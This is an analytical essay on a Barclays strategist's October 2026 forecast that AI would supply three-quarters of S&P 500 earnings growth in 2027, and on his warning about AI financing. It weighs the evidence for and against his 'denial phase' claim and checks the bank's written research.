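# Barclays' October 2026 warning on AI, S&amp;P 500 earnings and investor complacency

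## What Barclays said in October 2026 and how well it is sourced

In late October 2026, Alex Altmann, a strategist at the British bank Barclays, forecast that the companies building and supplying artificial intelligence would provide about three-quarters of the growth in S&P 500 profits in 2027. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large companies listed in the United States. Altmann made the forecast on Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast about markets, where he also warned that investors were in a "denial phase" about the trouble some heavily indebted AI companies were having raising money. Print coverage of the forecast also cited a Barclays survey in which 60% of investors saw AI financing as a problem.

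*AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* (Rijo, 2026) reported both figures the day after the recording. Luís Rijo founded PPC Land, the site that published the article, in 2016 and writes there for buyers of online advertising. The 75% is an estimate that one strategist offered in conversation, while the 60% is a measurement whose usefulness depends on whom the bank asked and what it asked them.

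### What the figures refer to

Analysts usually state the profit of the S&P 500 as earnings per share (EPS), the combined annual profit of the index's companies in dollars per unit of the index. At the start of 2026 they expected EPS of a little more than $310 for the year. Carlson (2026) noted in *Earnings & Expectations* that by 30 October analysts had raised this estimate by nearly 20%, and that profits had grown almost 30% on the year while the index had gained about 12%.

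Altmann's three-quarters is a share of the growth in EPS from 2026 to 2027, and a group of companies can supply most of that growth while earning a much smaller share of the total. Such forecasts can also be far off. In Carlson's figures, analysts' forecasts were much too low for a year that had already begun, and Altmann was dividing up the growth for 2027 before that year had started.

The financing warning is about capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets. For AI, these are chips and data centers. Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. They can draw on large established businesses, and Rijo points out that advertising income covers much of this spending. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are smaller companies that rent out AI computing power and borrow heavily to build it.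 They have no comparable businesses to draw on, so they depend on lenders.

A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, and it rises when the price falls. The credit spread is the extra yield a borrower pays over government bonds, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Oracle, a software company, has become a large builder of data centers. The spread on its ten-year bonds rose from a little over 200 basis points to nearly 370 in about two months, according to 金融界's *AI交易急转！巴克莱：2026年至今已融资4620亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Barclays note of 1 December. On a billion dollars of new ten-year debt, that increase would raise what Oracle pays above the US government's rate from some $20 million a year to about $37 million.

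### The Odd Lots interview

Altmann is Barclays' global head of equities tactical strategies. Barclays (2024) described the role as new when it announced his appointment, and placed it under the head of equities distribution, which deals with investing clients. His task was to produce ideas that would "drive and monetise actionable market content". He had previously run a portfolio at the hedge fund Millennium and, before that, led equity trading strategy at Citigroup for ten years.

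A strategist in his position hears constantly from large investors, so he is a good witness to their mood. He is a less obvious authority on the profits of the whole index, since the bank's research department publishes its own forecasts. He also has a commercial reason to say something striking, because clients trade on striking ideas. But this applies to both bullish and bearish ideas, so it gives little reason to suspect bias in either direction.

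The hosts, Tracy Alloway and Joe Weisenthal, recorded the episode with Altmann on 28 October, during a busy week for AI shares. Two days earlier Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had filed to go public. On the 28th the Federal Reserve announced its interest-rate decision, Oracle issued long-term guidance, and Alphabet and Microsoft published quarterly results that sent their shares in opposite directions. The Alphabet and Microsoft results came out during the recording, and the chapter on them starts in the 32nd minute of a video that lasts nearly 40 minutes, so Altmann had probably given most of his views before he knew of them.

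Altmann said investors shared a bullish view of AI, and that a sample of them in the United States, Europe and Asia would be overwhelmingly positive. He summarized the consensus as "We're not stopping this train." He based this on many conversations and gave no count, so it should be kept separate from the survey. The phrase "denial phase" comes from a popular chart of speculative bubbles, where "denial" is the first fall after the peak. Altmann qualified the comparison, telling the hosts that he would not claim the bubble had burst.

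Some of the wording associated with the interview comes from PPC Land. In the line beneath his headline, Rijo asked what could end the denial phase. The headline also credits the forecast to Barclays, although Altmann gave it as his own on a podcast. Rijo describes most of the numbers as Altmann's estimates or Barclays' research "offered in conversation", and he warns that YouTube's automatic transcript garbles several company names and figures.

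That warning matters because there appears to be no edited public transcript and no second detailed account of the episode. Anyone can check the figures in the video, which is public, but readers who rely on print have only Rijo's account. In his opening sentence, Rijo paraphrases the forecast and quotes only the words "denial phase".

Rijo's paraphrase is ambiguous on one point that a direct quotation might have resolved. He writes that three-quarters of S&P 500 profit growth will come from the AI ecosystem, "with about two-thirds from semiconductors alone". If the two-thirds is a share of all profit growth, chipmakers account for nearly all of AI's contribution, and the rest of the ecosystem adds only about eight percentage points. If it is a share of AI's three-quarters, chipmakers supply half of all growth and other AI companies a quarter. The first reading would make the index's growth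 depend much more on chip orders.

The phrase "AI ecosystem" is also loose, because there is no standard list of the companies in it. Chipmakers plainly belong. Any percentage depends heavily on whether the term also covers makers of electrical equipment for data centers, or the hyperscalers, whose profits come largely from advertising, software and retail. People outside the bank cannot reproduce the 75% without a list of companies, but they can use other analysts' figures to judge whether it is plausible.

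Barclays also had a conflict of interest, which Weisenthal disclosed on air. It is one of 22 banks underwriting Anthropic's share offering, meaning that they sell the new shares to investors. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley lead the offering. Weisenthal said that he and Alloway would not ask their guest, Altmann, about Anthropic, and only the hosts discussed the company in the episode.

An underwriter benefits when investors are eager for AI shares, so an employee who warns that they are overlooking a danger is hardly promoting the offering. If anything, this makes the warning a little more credible. The 75% figure fits that argument less well, because an optimist can take it as a measure of how much money AI is making. The restriction also limited what Altmann could say about how the build-out is financed, because it ruled out discussing Anthropic, one of the largest AI laboratories and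 one of the companies whose income has to justify the build-out. Barclays' own strategists later listed the revenue growth of AI laboratories among the main uncertainties in their outlook.

### Barclays' written research

Barclays' researchers had been writing about dependence on AI for some time before the interview. In *Q1 2026 Global Outlook*, Rajadhyaksha, Todorova and colleagues called AI the most important driver of US economic growth. On 9 October, less than three weeks before Altmann spoke, a team under the strategist Emmanuel Cau predicted that world share prices would keep rising until the end of the year if bond yields and oil prices held steady and confidence in AI investment lasted. According to 钛媒体's *巴克莱：预计全球股市在年底前将继续走高*, a Chinese news brief, the same team wrote that AI profits were supporting American shares but that the market was fragile because it increasingly depended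 on a few technology companies.

Altmann's concern about concentration was therefore not new at Barclays. The charge that investors are in denial is harder to find in the bank's written work. Cau's team acknowledged the danger by making its forecast of rising prices conditional on confidence in AI, but that falls short of telling clients that they are refusing to see it.

The closest written match to the 75% came three weeks after the interview, in a 19 November note from Barclays' equity strategists. They calculated that semiconductors, hardware and capital goods would supply 73% of the expected growth in S&P 500 profit while making up only 32% of the index by weight. They forecast that EPS would rise 15%, from $377 in 2026 to $434 in 2027. These figures come from 金融界's *巴克莱：AI增长故事未终结，2027年标普500盈利仍有望增15%* (2026), which reproduces a digest by another Chinese outlet, Gelonghui, so they too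 are second-hand.

The strategists' 73% makes Altmann's 75% look close to the bank's house view, but it doesn't confirm his estimate, because the two figures measure different things. The strategists counted three whole industry groups, which include many capital goods manufacturers with little connection to AI and exclude Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Altmann, according to Rijo, counted an ecosystem. The two-point gap may therefore be partly a coincidence. Both figures also come from Barclays, so the 73% is weaker support than an outsider's estimate would be.

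The written research also differs from the interview in emphasis. The November strategists named the concentration of profits as their chief risk but concluded that AI-driven growth remained solid despite the recent selling of technology shares. A separate Barclays outlook, published the same day, was graver in tone. MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026) reports its argument that consumer spending, company results and AI capex had held up the American economy for much of the past year, and that the first two would be "irrelevant" if the AI trade really was unwinding. Even so, the bank set a 2027 target of 8,700 for the S&P 500, about twenty times its EPS forecast for that year.

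Barclays has therefore expressed several views on AI, most of them after the interview. The November and December notes were written after a market fall that Altmann had not seen. Readers can use them to check whether his estimate was reasonable, but not to find out what he based it on.

### The survey

The 60% figure from the survey is weaker evidence than the figure given on the podcast, because Barclays appears not to have published the survey. Its date, the number and type of investors who responded, and the wording of the question are not public.

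Such details are available for other surveys. For its study of AI in credit markets, the bank questioned 410 institutional investors across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, according to Hedgeweek's *AI boosting credit investment workflows rather than replacing traders, finds Barclays survey*. With a random sample of that size, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. With 100 respondents, the margin would be nearly ten points, and the true figure could be as low as about 50%. A bank's own clients are not a random sample, so a survey of them has more uncertainty than these margins show, by an amount nobody can calculate.

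The type of investor matters as much as the number. Bond investors focus on whether borrowers can pay, while shareholders have more reason to look at growth. A result of 60% would therefore suggest surprising calm among bond investors, but among technology fund managers it would suggest that the worry had spread widely.

A single question about "a problem" can also group together investors who see financing as a problem for a few neoclouds, for the AI build-out as a whole or for their own fund. The other 40% are just as hard to interpret. They may have thought the financing sound, had no opinion, or ranked another danger higher on a list that allowed only one choice.

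The 60% figure could mean something quite different depending on when Barclays polled investors. Neocloud shares began to fall sharply at the end of September, according to 金融界's summary of Barclays' 1 December note. If the bank polled investors before then, 60% saw the problem before the market did. If it polled them in late October, 40% still saw no problem after a month of selling, which would fit Altmann's description much better. There is no earlier or later result for the same question, so the figure cannot show whether concern was rising or fading.

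A majority of the investors in Barclays' survey, 60%, saw a problem. Rijo's word "only" before that figure reflects his judgment that more of them should have been worried. He may well be right, given the trouble neoclouds were already having with their lenders.

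## The case that investors were ignoring a financing problem

Lenders had begun to turn away the most indebted AI builders, while shareholders were as keen on AI as ever. Altmann's case rests on this contrast and does not need the survey.

### Altmann's argument

Altmann began with the bullish consensus, which he had summed up as "We're not stopping this train." Rijo writes that this agreement was what worried him. When almost everyone who wants an asset already owns it, few new buyers are left and many owners could sell. The Information's *Why Wall Street's Big, Bad Bears Aren't Ready to Bet Against AI* reported that even professional pessimists have hesitated to bet against AI. Their hesitation is weak evidence of what they believe, though, because betting against a share loses money for as long as the share keeps rising.

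Meanwhile, the builders with the most debt were struggling to borrow. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, according to a chart in Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter. Debt sales vary widely from month to month, so comparing two months may exaggerate the fall. But Parekh also quotes a data center executive who told the *Financial Times* that raising money had become much harder.

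According to Rijo's summary, Altmann thinks the neoclouds are an early warning sign. The usual reason for watching such borrowers is that nervous lenders refuse the weakest customers first. A neocloud that cannot borrow has to stop building and orders fewer chips, which reduces chipmakers' profits even though the chipmakers have little debt trouble of their own. Lenders' doubts about a few small companies could therefore affect the S&P 500.

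Shareholders who know all this and stay calm must think the trouble will be limited to a few companies that borrowed too much. That view is defensible, because if a neocloud fails, its customers will still want computing power, and a richer company can buy its data centers cheaply. But Altmann suspects that so many investors are ignoring the warning more because they are excited about AI than because they have reasoned this way.

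Rijo notes that the stock market now depends heavily on AI spending continuing, and the podcast's description listed "the KOSPI-fication of the S&P 500" as a topic. The KOSPI is South Korea's main share index, in which two memory-chip makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, carry enormous weight. If AI failed to supply its share of the growth that Barclays' strategists later forecast for 2027, which would be three-quarters by Altmann's figure, S&P 500 EPS would rise less than 4%, to about $391.

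The neoclouds' difficulties are a useful early warning only if they spread to other companies, and this is the weakest part of Altmann's argument. Neoclouds may be struggling because theirs is a poor business, with expensive debt and a few large customers. Altmann has much better evidence about the mood of shareholders than he has that the difficulties will spread.

He held to the view, however, in a note to clients in mid-November, after a sharp fall in share prices. He wrote that his judgment of the market's difficulties, which had kept his team cautious since late May, had not fundamentally changed. The note appears in a Chinese news report, 中金在线's *巴克莱自3月以来首次战术性看多美股 近期抛售已为短期反弹创造条件* (2026). That caution had cost little. The S&P 500 was up 10% for the year in mid-May and about 12% at the end of October, so an investor who stayed out of the market between those dates missed a gain of roughly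 2%.

### The bubble chart

The author of the chart behind Altmann's word "denial" is Jean-Paul Rodrigue, a transport geographer who long taught at Hofstra University in New York. He drew it in 2008, according to lanternweb.pages.dev's *Stages in a bubble*, an investment commentary. The chart is a single curve of price against time, and in *Stages in a Bubble*, the web page that accompanies it, Rodrigue divides the curve into four phases:

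1. Stealth. Well-informed investors buy quietly, at high risk, because nobody has yet proved their idea. Prices creep up and the public doesn't notice.
2. Awareness. More investors see the rise and join in. Some early buyers take profits, which can cause one or more short sell-offs, and towards the end of the phase the press takes an interest.
3. Mania. The public buys because prices have been rising, often with borrowed money, while the early investors sell. People explain the high prices by saying that the fundamentals have changed for good.
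4. Blow-off. Some event makes everyone realize at roughly the same time that the situation has changed. Prices fall much faster than they rose, and owners with too much debt go bankrupt.

Smaller labels along the curve name investors' moods. New Trader U's *Market Cycles Chart* (2022), a guide on a trading blog, lists greed, delusion and "new paradigm" on the way up to the peak, then denial, "return to normal", fear, capitulation and despair on the way down. Denial is therefore the start of the blow-off, when, in Rodrigue's account, "many try to reassure the public that this is just a temporary setback". According to New Trader U, investors keep their shares at this point because they think of them as good long-term investments that will return to their old highs.

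Altmann's phrase "denial phase" is hard to reconcile with his statement that he would not claim the bubble had burst, because the chart places denial after the peak. He may have been thinking of the neoclouds, whose shares had already been falling for a month, or he may have meant the attitude rather than the position on the curve. Either way, he was claiming less than the phrase suggests.

The chart cannot show whether a peak has passed. It has no scale on either axis, so it doesn't specify how far prices must fall, or for how long, before a dip counts as denial. Rodrigue calls his division into four phases simplistic, and his awareness phase includes sell-offs from which prices recover to new highs. During those sell-offs, as in the denial phase, investors see prices fall from a record while many people expect a recovery. In *The stages of bubbles*, mrzepczynski (2023) calls the model a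 narrative that describes bubbles without predicting them or identifying their causes. The criticism about prediction is right, but the one about causes is slightly unfair, since Rodrigue blames central banks for supplying too much credit.

Some people who have used the chart to locate the market have been badly wrong. In April 2020 the fund manager John Hussman placed American shares at "return to normal", with fear, capitulation and despair still to come, according to a MarketWatch article in Lode's *why return to normal could mean* (2020). Hussman compared conditions with those of May 2001, December 2007 and May 2008, each of which came before a steep fall. But the S&P 500 reached a record that August and kept rising through 2021. The commentary at lanternweb.pages.dev applied the chart to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, when its shares were 9% below their peak. The shares later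 rose far above that peak.

Credit scares can also pass. In the summer of 1998, the S&P 500 fell by nearly a fifth around the time Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, ran into trouble. The index was back at a record by late November, and the dot-com boom lasted another 16 months. An investor who sold that August, believing the market was in denial, would have been right that a bubble was forming but would have missed most of its gains.

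Professionals disagreed in this way about AI. In *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May that Julian Emanuel of the investment firm Evercore ISI thought the rally felt like 1999, the last full year before the dot-com crash. The fund manager Dan Niles, looking at the same prices, thought it was closer to 1997.

*Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978), by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, is a better historical guide for Altmann's purpose. Kindleberger described a period of "distress" between the euphoria of a boom and the panic that may end it. During this period, borrowers begin to have trouble meeting their obligations, and people start to fear a rush for cash. The symptoms include bankruptcies and a widening gap between the interest rates that weak and strong borrowers pay. Distress can last for days or years, and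 it can fade without a crash. The neoclouds' difficulties fit this description closely. Anyone can check for distress in interest rates and defaults, which makes it much easier to observe than a state of mind such as denial.

### Could the charge of denial be proved wrong?

The charge as Altmann made it fits almost any movement in prices. A further fall in AI shares would count as investors moving from denial to fear, and a recovery would count as the chart's "return to normal", a rally that comes before the worst of the decline.

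In mid-November Altmann's desk turned bullish on American shares for the first time since March, 中金在线 reported, but only for a short rebound. It planned to consider selling once the S&P 500 had gained 5% or 6% that month, and Altmann warned that shares might come under pressure again in December. That forecast fits the chart's "return to normal", but it also fits a routine trade after a steep fall, so it doesn't show whether the chart is useful.

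The claim that investors were in denial would be easier to test with a deadline. If within a year the neoclouds could borrow at lower spreads and AI shares had passed their old highs, it would be hard to argue that shareholders who held on in October 2026 had been in denial. The test would still be imperfect, because those shareholders might have ignored a real danger and been lucky.

A fairer test would be what investors did at the time. Investors in denial about a risk have heard of it but keep the same holdings, ask for no higher return and buy no protection. Bond investors were not in denial by this standard, because they had cut back their lending and were demanding much higher yields from Oracle. This weakens the broadest form of Altmann's argument, since the borrowing trouble he pointed to existed only because some investors were taking the danger seriously.

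The charge can still hold against shareholders, but only if it means that they knew of the danger and gave it too little weight. They could hardly have missed the news. Parekh records that in the two weeks before the interview, the *Financial Times*, *The New York Times* and Axios all ran articles on the strain in AI borrowing. By mid-November, hedge funds had cut their shareholdings to nearly the lowest level in a year, according to Barclays' figures, although small investors were still buying. But the funds made those cuts after prices had dropped, so the cuts are weak evidence of what the funds believed in October.

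Another sign of denial would be a habit of arguing that no news about AI is bad. Axios' *Everything is coming up roses for the AI trade* recorded an early example in December 2025, ten months before Altmann spoke. It listed the main risks and the reasons Wall Street's optimists gave for welcoming each one. The optimists said falling technology shares were healthy because they showed that investors had become choosier. The largest technology companies were spending about two-thirds of their cash flow on AI infrastructure, but Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, said the cash had previously been "just collecting dust". Optimists also welcomed local opposition to data centers because it would prevent overbuilding. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist who thought the bubble was already starting to burst, called this treatment of bad signs as good ones "classic financial sentiment".

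The list is good evidence that the habit existed before the financing trouble, but weaker evidence that the optimists were wrong. Axios was collecting the most cheerful replies it could find, and some of them were factual. Nvidia's shares, for example, then cost 23 times its annual earnings, compared with 140 times for Cisco, an early internet equipment maker, before the dot-com crash. A fall in earnings could prove that argument wrong, so it isn't denial. The reply about idle cash is more worrying because it would justify any amount of spending.

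### Eisman's harsher version

Steve Eisman became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, a story told in the book and film *The Big Short*. The title of Tully's *Big Short legend Steve Eisman says everyone is buying the wrong AI* (2026) indicates that in June 2026 he was still criticizing investors' choice of companies. By December he was criticizing the index itself, arguing on his podcast that anyone who owns the S&P 500 now holds a leveraged bet on AI capital spending, according to the summary in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman* (2026).

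Eisman bases this on concentration. By his count, roughly ten companies make up about 40% of the index's value, close to Lichtenberg's May figure of 41% for the ten largest. Phillips (2026), in *I Have Not Felt This Gut Punched Since 2008*, reports Eisman's broader estimate that AI and the companies it fuels are probably at least 60% of the index. Someone who buys an index fund to spread their risk therefore ends up with a large position in one industry. Goldman Sachs analysts had reached a similar view in the spring, when they called the S&P 500 "one big trade".

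"Leveraged" is used loosely here, and it is more defensible if it means that the profits behind the index are unusually sensitive to capex. The word normally means borrowing to enlarge a bet, and most people who own index funds haven't borrowed to buy them. A chipmaker's sales come from its customers' capex, and many of its costs stay the same when orders drop, so its profits can fall by a larger percentage than its sales.

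Eisman compares the situation with 2008, when the market also depended on a single story. He points to circular financing, in which Nvidia invests in companies that then buy its chips, and to the possibility that governments will ban new data centers. He thinks the wider economy could do little to soften a shock because inflation is stuck at 3.7%, the Federal Reserve is raising interest rates, and households are saving less than 4% of their income.

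His most surprising claim is that a 10% to 30% slowdown in the AI build-out would be the good outcome, because the alternative is a bust like the one that followed the dot-com boom. How good depends on what the percentage refers to. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on AI this year and plans to spend $150 billion next year. If a 30% slowdown means that the growth rate drops from 50% to 35%, spending still rises to $135 billion and the company's suppliers hardly suffer. If it means spending 30% less than planned, spending rises only to $105 billion and the suppliers' growth nearly stops. If it means spending 30% less than this year, spending falls to $70 billion and chipmakers' profits collapse. By his own account of the index, that last case would be very painful for its investors.

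At least one optimist has made an argument similar to Eisman's. In 2025, Axios quoted Jeffrey Favuzza, a technology strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who described local resistance to data centers as a "very healthy natural governor" on the market. Eisman is not an optimist, but he also thinks that the industry is safer if something slows it down, so calling a setback good news is not always a sign of denial.

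Altmann watches the neoclouds, at the edge of the industry, for signs of what may happen to larger companies, while Eisman worries about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at its center. In November Eisman argued that OpenAI's collapse could cause an immediate recession. Lange (2026), in *'Big Short' Investor Steve Eisman Says OpenAI's Collapse Could Trigger an Immediate*, describes the company as central to a network of spending that connects six of the largest companies on the market. If several neoclouds failed while OpenAI went on raising money easily, Altmann's warning would have come true in part, but Eisman's fear would be neither confirmed nor refuted.

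They also disagree about how much investors' beliefs matter. Altmann's charge fails if shareholders understood the financing risk and judged the likely return worth it. Eisman's argument would still stand in that case, because an index fund holds the same ten companies whatever its owner thinks of them. His argument is therefore stronger, but it is less useful for timing a decline, since the index was already highly concentrated in May, months before the neoclouds' shares began to slide.

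## The case that AI profits are sound and the fall is a correction

Barclays' research department looked at the same companies as Altmann and Eisman, after a much worse month for the companies' shares, and concluded that their profits would hold up at least through 2027.

### Barclays' outlook for 2027

Ajay Rajadhyaksha, Barclays' global chairman of research, set out this view on 19 November 2026. By then the PHLX index of chipmakers' shares had dropped 34% from its June peak. According to MarketWatch, he regarded the fall as a correction, in which investors were moving money from AI into healthcare, defense and cyclical companies. A correction is conventionally a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and the term doesn't rule out a larger fall. He expected the industry to build too much eventually, but not in 2027.

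Company results supported him. About 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported for the third quarter beat analysts' forecasts, and profits were up 31% from a year earlier. The profit growth is more impressive, because most companies beat forecasts in an ordinary quarter too. Analysts expected profits to rise another 15% in 2027, which would complete the strongest three years in decades.

A team under Venu Krishna, the bank's head of US equity strategy, had published the 8,700 target for the S&P 500 three days earlier. The team had trimmed it from 8,800, according to 东方财富网's *巴克莱策略师预计标普500指数到2027年底有15%的上涨空间* (2026), a Chinese news brief. The new target was 15% above the index at the time. The bank also forecasts 15% EPS growth, so the target assumes that investors will keep paying the same price for each dollar of profit, and nothing else in the forecast would offset a shortfall in profits.

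Rajadhyaksha's remark that healthy consumers and company results would be "irrelevant" if the AI trade unraveled reflects the same outlook. He reasoned that most of the world's trillion-dollar companies depend on AI, so a collapse would lower share prices generally, making households poorer and leading them to spend less. He also estimated that AI had added more than one percentage point to US economic growth in 2026. The economy grew only 2.7% in the first three quarters. Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* similarly forecasts that the United States would enter a recession if an AI bubble burst, though one more like that of 2001 than 2008.

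Barclays' researchers and Altmann agree that a collapse would be very damaging, but they differ on how likely it is. The optimists' answer depends on demand for computing, the hyperscalers' cash, the price of chip shares and the revenue of AI laboratories.

### Demand for computing exceeds supply

In mid-October the AI build-out was still short of supply heading into 2027, according to *Here's the Bull Case for NVIDIA, Micron, and SanDisk for 2027* (Jadeja, 2026). The memory chip maker Micron had already sold most of its 2027 output under contract, according to *Why Wall Street's 2028 Fears Ignore Micron's Locked-In 2027 Cash* (Sirois, 2026). Both articles promote the shares they discuss, but a contract is better evidence than a forecast because a customer would have to break it to back out. Builders have also begun work on about 70% to 80% of the American data center capacity that could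 open in 2027, according to 金融界's summary of the bank's 19 November equity note.

The usual objection is that a chip glut could come in 2028. During a shortage, customers order more chips than they need and manufacturers add factories, so the new supply can arrive just as orders fall. Sirois was answering investors who feared this kind of bust in memory chips. Their fear matters now because a share's price reflects many years of profit. At 15 times annual earnings, one year's profit is less than 7% of the share price, however secure that profit is.

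Optimists can reply that Barclays made a claim only about 2027, and that the contracts support it. But the bank expects hyperscalers to spend 55% of that year's capex in the second half, including 29% in the last quarter, so a delay of a few months would push much of it into 2028. The evidence on demand supports a forecast of 2027 profits well, but it supports a forecast of share prices at the end of that year much less. According to a UBS note quoted by Ma (2026) in *Stock market correction?*, investors were already asking whether the spending could sustain profits into 2028.

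### The largest spenders have strong cash flow

Krishna made this argument in late 2025 on *The Flip Side*, a Barclays podcast, in a debate with his colleague Brad Rogoff. He said the hyperscalers were paying for most of their capex with cash from their operations and had little debt for their size. Their capex was about 25% of sales, compared with 40% for telecommunications companies in the early 2000s. Rogoff answered that capex was growing about 30% a year and sales only 10% to 15%, so the ratio would keep rising.

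Capex has since grown even faster than Rogoff assumed. Times of Oman's *AI stocks seen leading US earnings growth with 48% annualised growth* (2026) reports figures that the investment bank Jefferies compiled in August for four large American hyperscalers. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell from $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They spent $165 billion on capex that quarter, about 96% of the cash their businesses produced, so to spend much more they have to earn more or borrow.

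The combined cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon rose 38% in a year to $126 billion a quarter. Their customers had signed contracts for another $2.34 trillion, more than four and a half years of revenue at that rate. But that revenue depends on the customers being able to pay, and some of the largest are AI laboratories that must raise money to pay for computing.

Unlike the neoclouds, the hyperscalers can also protect themselves by cutting capex, which, as Krishna pointed out, immediately increases free cash flow. This is a strong reason to think they will survive a slowdown, but not that S&P 500 profits will keep growing, because the money they saved would have been chipmakers' revenue. Krishna estimated in 2025 that a 20% fall in data center capex over two years would reduce S&P 500 profits by a mid-single-digit percentage. He thought the damage would be limited because few industries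 apart from semiconductors relied heavily on data centers. Chipmakers now earn a larger share of the index's profits, so the same cut would probably reduce those profits by more.

### Chip shares had already become much cheaper

Investors judge how expensive a share is by its price-to-earnings multiple, the price divided by a year's profit per share. A forward multiple uses the profit analysts expect over the coming year. In the 2025 debate, Krishna said large technology and chip companies traded at about 29 times forward earnings. A year later, Rajadhyaksha wrote that the leading chip companies traded at "three to four times forward earnings", like cyclical companies in distress, and that a long bull market was unlikely to end at such prices.

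That figure is almost certainly wrong for leading chipmakers as a group. Nvidia traded at 13 times expected earnings on 8 November (Duprey, 2026, *Why Nvidia at 13 Times Expected Earnings Still Isn't Cheap*). Two weeks later, its shares were 48% below their record and traded at 15 times earnings over the previous four quarters (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*). Rajadhyaksha may have meant only memory-chip makers. *The Smart Money AI Trade Could Look Very Different in 2027* (Jadeja, 2026) described the multiple of Micron, a memory-chip maker, as surprisingly low after its shares lost a quarter of their value in a week. The figure could also be a misprint for 13 to 14 times, which would fit Nvidia.

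His argument does not depend on the figure. Chip stocks' price-earnings ratios were at their lowest since 2022, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Semiconductor PEs at 2022 lows* (2026), and Krishna's team considered technology shares more attractively priced than at almost any time in a decade.

However, a low forward multiple is reassuring only if the expected profit arrives. Cyclical shares often look cheapest just before their profits fall. If Nvidia earned half of what analysts expected, an investor who thought they were paying 13 times earnings would have paid 26 times. Duprey warned that a few shaky assumptions could quickly erase the apparent discount. Forecasts for chipmakers have had larger average errors over the past 20 years than those for any other sector, according to Barclays data cited by 李 in *若芯片盈利下修15%，标普500还能维持两位数上涨？*.

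Rajadhyaksha's best reply is that buyers in November 2026 needed less to go right than buyers a year earlier, because the lower price already reflected some disappointment. This is true, but it doesn't show that prices had stopped falling, and Krishna's team warned that tighter financial conditions could push valuations lower.

### AI laboratories could earn $376 billion in 2027

Data centers make money only if someone eventually pays for their output, and much of that money has to come through AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy computing power and sell access to their models. Barclays' equity strategists think the laboratories' combined revenue could reach $376 billion in 2027.

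金融界's summary describes this as a 174% increase over 2024, which can't be right. Revenue in 2024 would have to have been about $137 billion for a 174% increase to bring it to $376 billion, and OpenAI, the largest laboratory that year, took in only about $4 billion. The base year is almost certainly 2026, so the laboratories would have to nearly triple their revenue in a single year.

Barclays tested whether customers could afford this. According to the summary, the laboratories would reach the target if American companies' revenue grew 10% in 2027 and AI's share of spending on information technology (IT) rose from 5% to 7.5%. The test is appealing because 7.5% sounds modest. But if IT budgets grow in line with company revenue, these assumptions raise spending on AI by much less than 174%:

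1.10 × (7.5 ÷ 5) = 1.65

AI spending would rise 65%, taking the laboratories from $137 billion to about $226 billion, which is $150 billion short of the target. If company revenue still grew 10%, AI's share of IT spending would have to reach about 12.5% to close the gap. Revenue growth matters much less than that share. If company revenue grew only 5%, AI spending would still rise by about 58%.

The full note may include money that the summary leaves out. AI laboratories also sell to consumers and to companies outside the United States, and businesses that replace staff with AI can pay for it with the wages they save. So the $376 billion is possible, but the test as reported doesn't show that it is likely.

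Competition could also hold revenue down. The main risks the strategists listed for their forecast included price pressure from open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and doubts about whether business customers earn a return. In August, Continuum Economics' *AI Equities* noted that Chinese open-source models cost businesses less and had been closing the gap with the best American ones, but it forecast that American models would pull ahead again with Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which Chinese AI companies cannot buy. Better models still might not bring in more revenue if cheaper ones are good enough for customers' work. Cheap models might help chipmakers for a while by encouraging people to use more AI, but the laboratories would have less money to pay for the data centers they have already ordered. This premise has the least evidence of the four.

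### Other forecasters also expect growth

Jefferies forecast in August that the profits of AI companies in the S&P 500 would grow 48% a year over 2026 and 2027, compared with 23% for the whole index and 12% for the index without them. Analysts expected profits outside AI to grow 14.9% in 2026, so the 12% average implies growth of roughly 9% in 2027. The forecast supports the optimists' case because it suggests that the rest of the index is healthy too. But Jefferies published it before the neoclouds' shares slid in the autumn, and many of the companies outside AI sell to the consumers who, according to Rajadhyaksha, would spend less if AI shares collapsed.

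Goldman Sachs expects a sharper slowdown. It forecasts that American companies' earnings growth will fall from 36% to 11% while global AI investment rises from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Peter Oppenheimer, the bank's chief global equity strategist, attributed pressure on profits to rising financing costs and depreciation, the spreading of an asset's cost over the years a company uses it.

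Depreciation helps explain how investment can soar while profit growth slows. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $100 billion of chips that it will use for five years, and the chipmaker earns $60 billion on the sale. The chipmaker reports its whole profit in the first year, while the hyperscaler reports a cost of $20 billion, so their combined profit rises by $40 billion. If the hyperscaler buys the same amount every year, the chipmaker keeps earning $60 billion a year, but depreciation doubles to $40 billion in the second year and the gain shrinks to $20 billion. In the third year the gain is zero, and after that the purchases reduce combined profit unless the hyperscaler earns enough by renting out the chips.

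Goldman traced nearly half of the growth in 2026 EPS to AI investment and expected that contribution to diminish. Ben Snider, its chief US equity strategist, said profits would "decelerate, not collapse". Goldman's forecast and Altmann's figure of three-quarters for AI's share of 2027 growth can both be right. AI would add less to profit growth than in 2026 but supply a larger share of it, because growth elsewhere would have slowed even more. Nearly half of 2026's 36% growth is almost 18 percentage points, while three-quarters of the 15% that Barclays' strategists forecast for 2027 is about 11.

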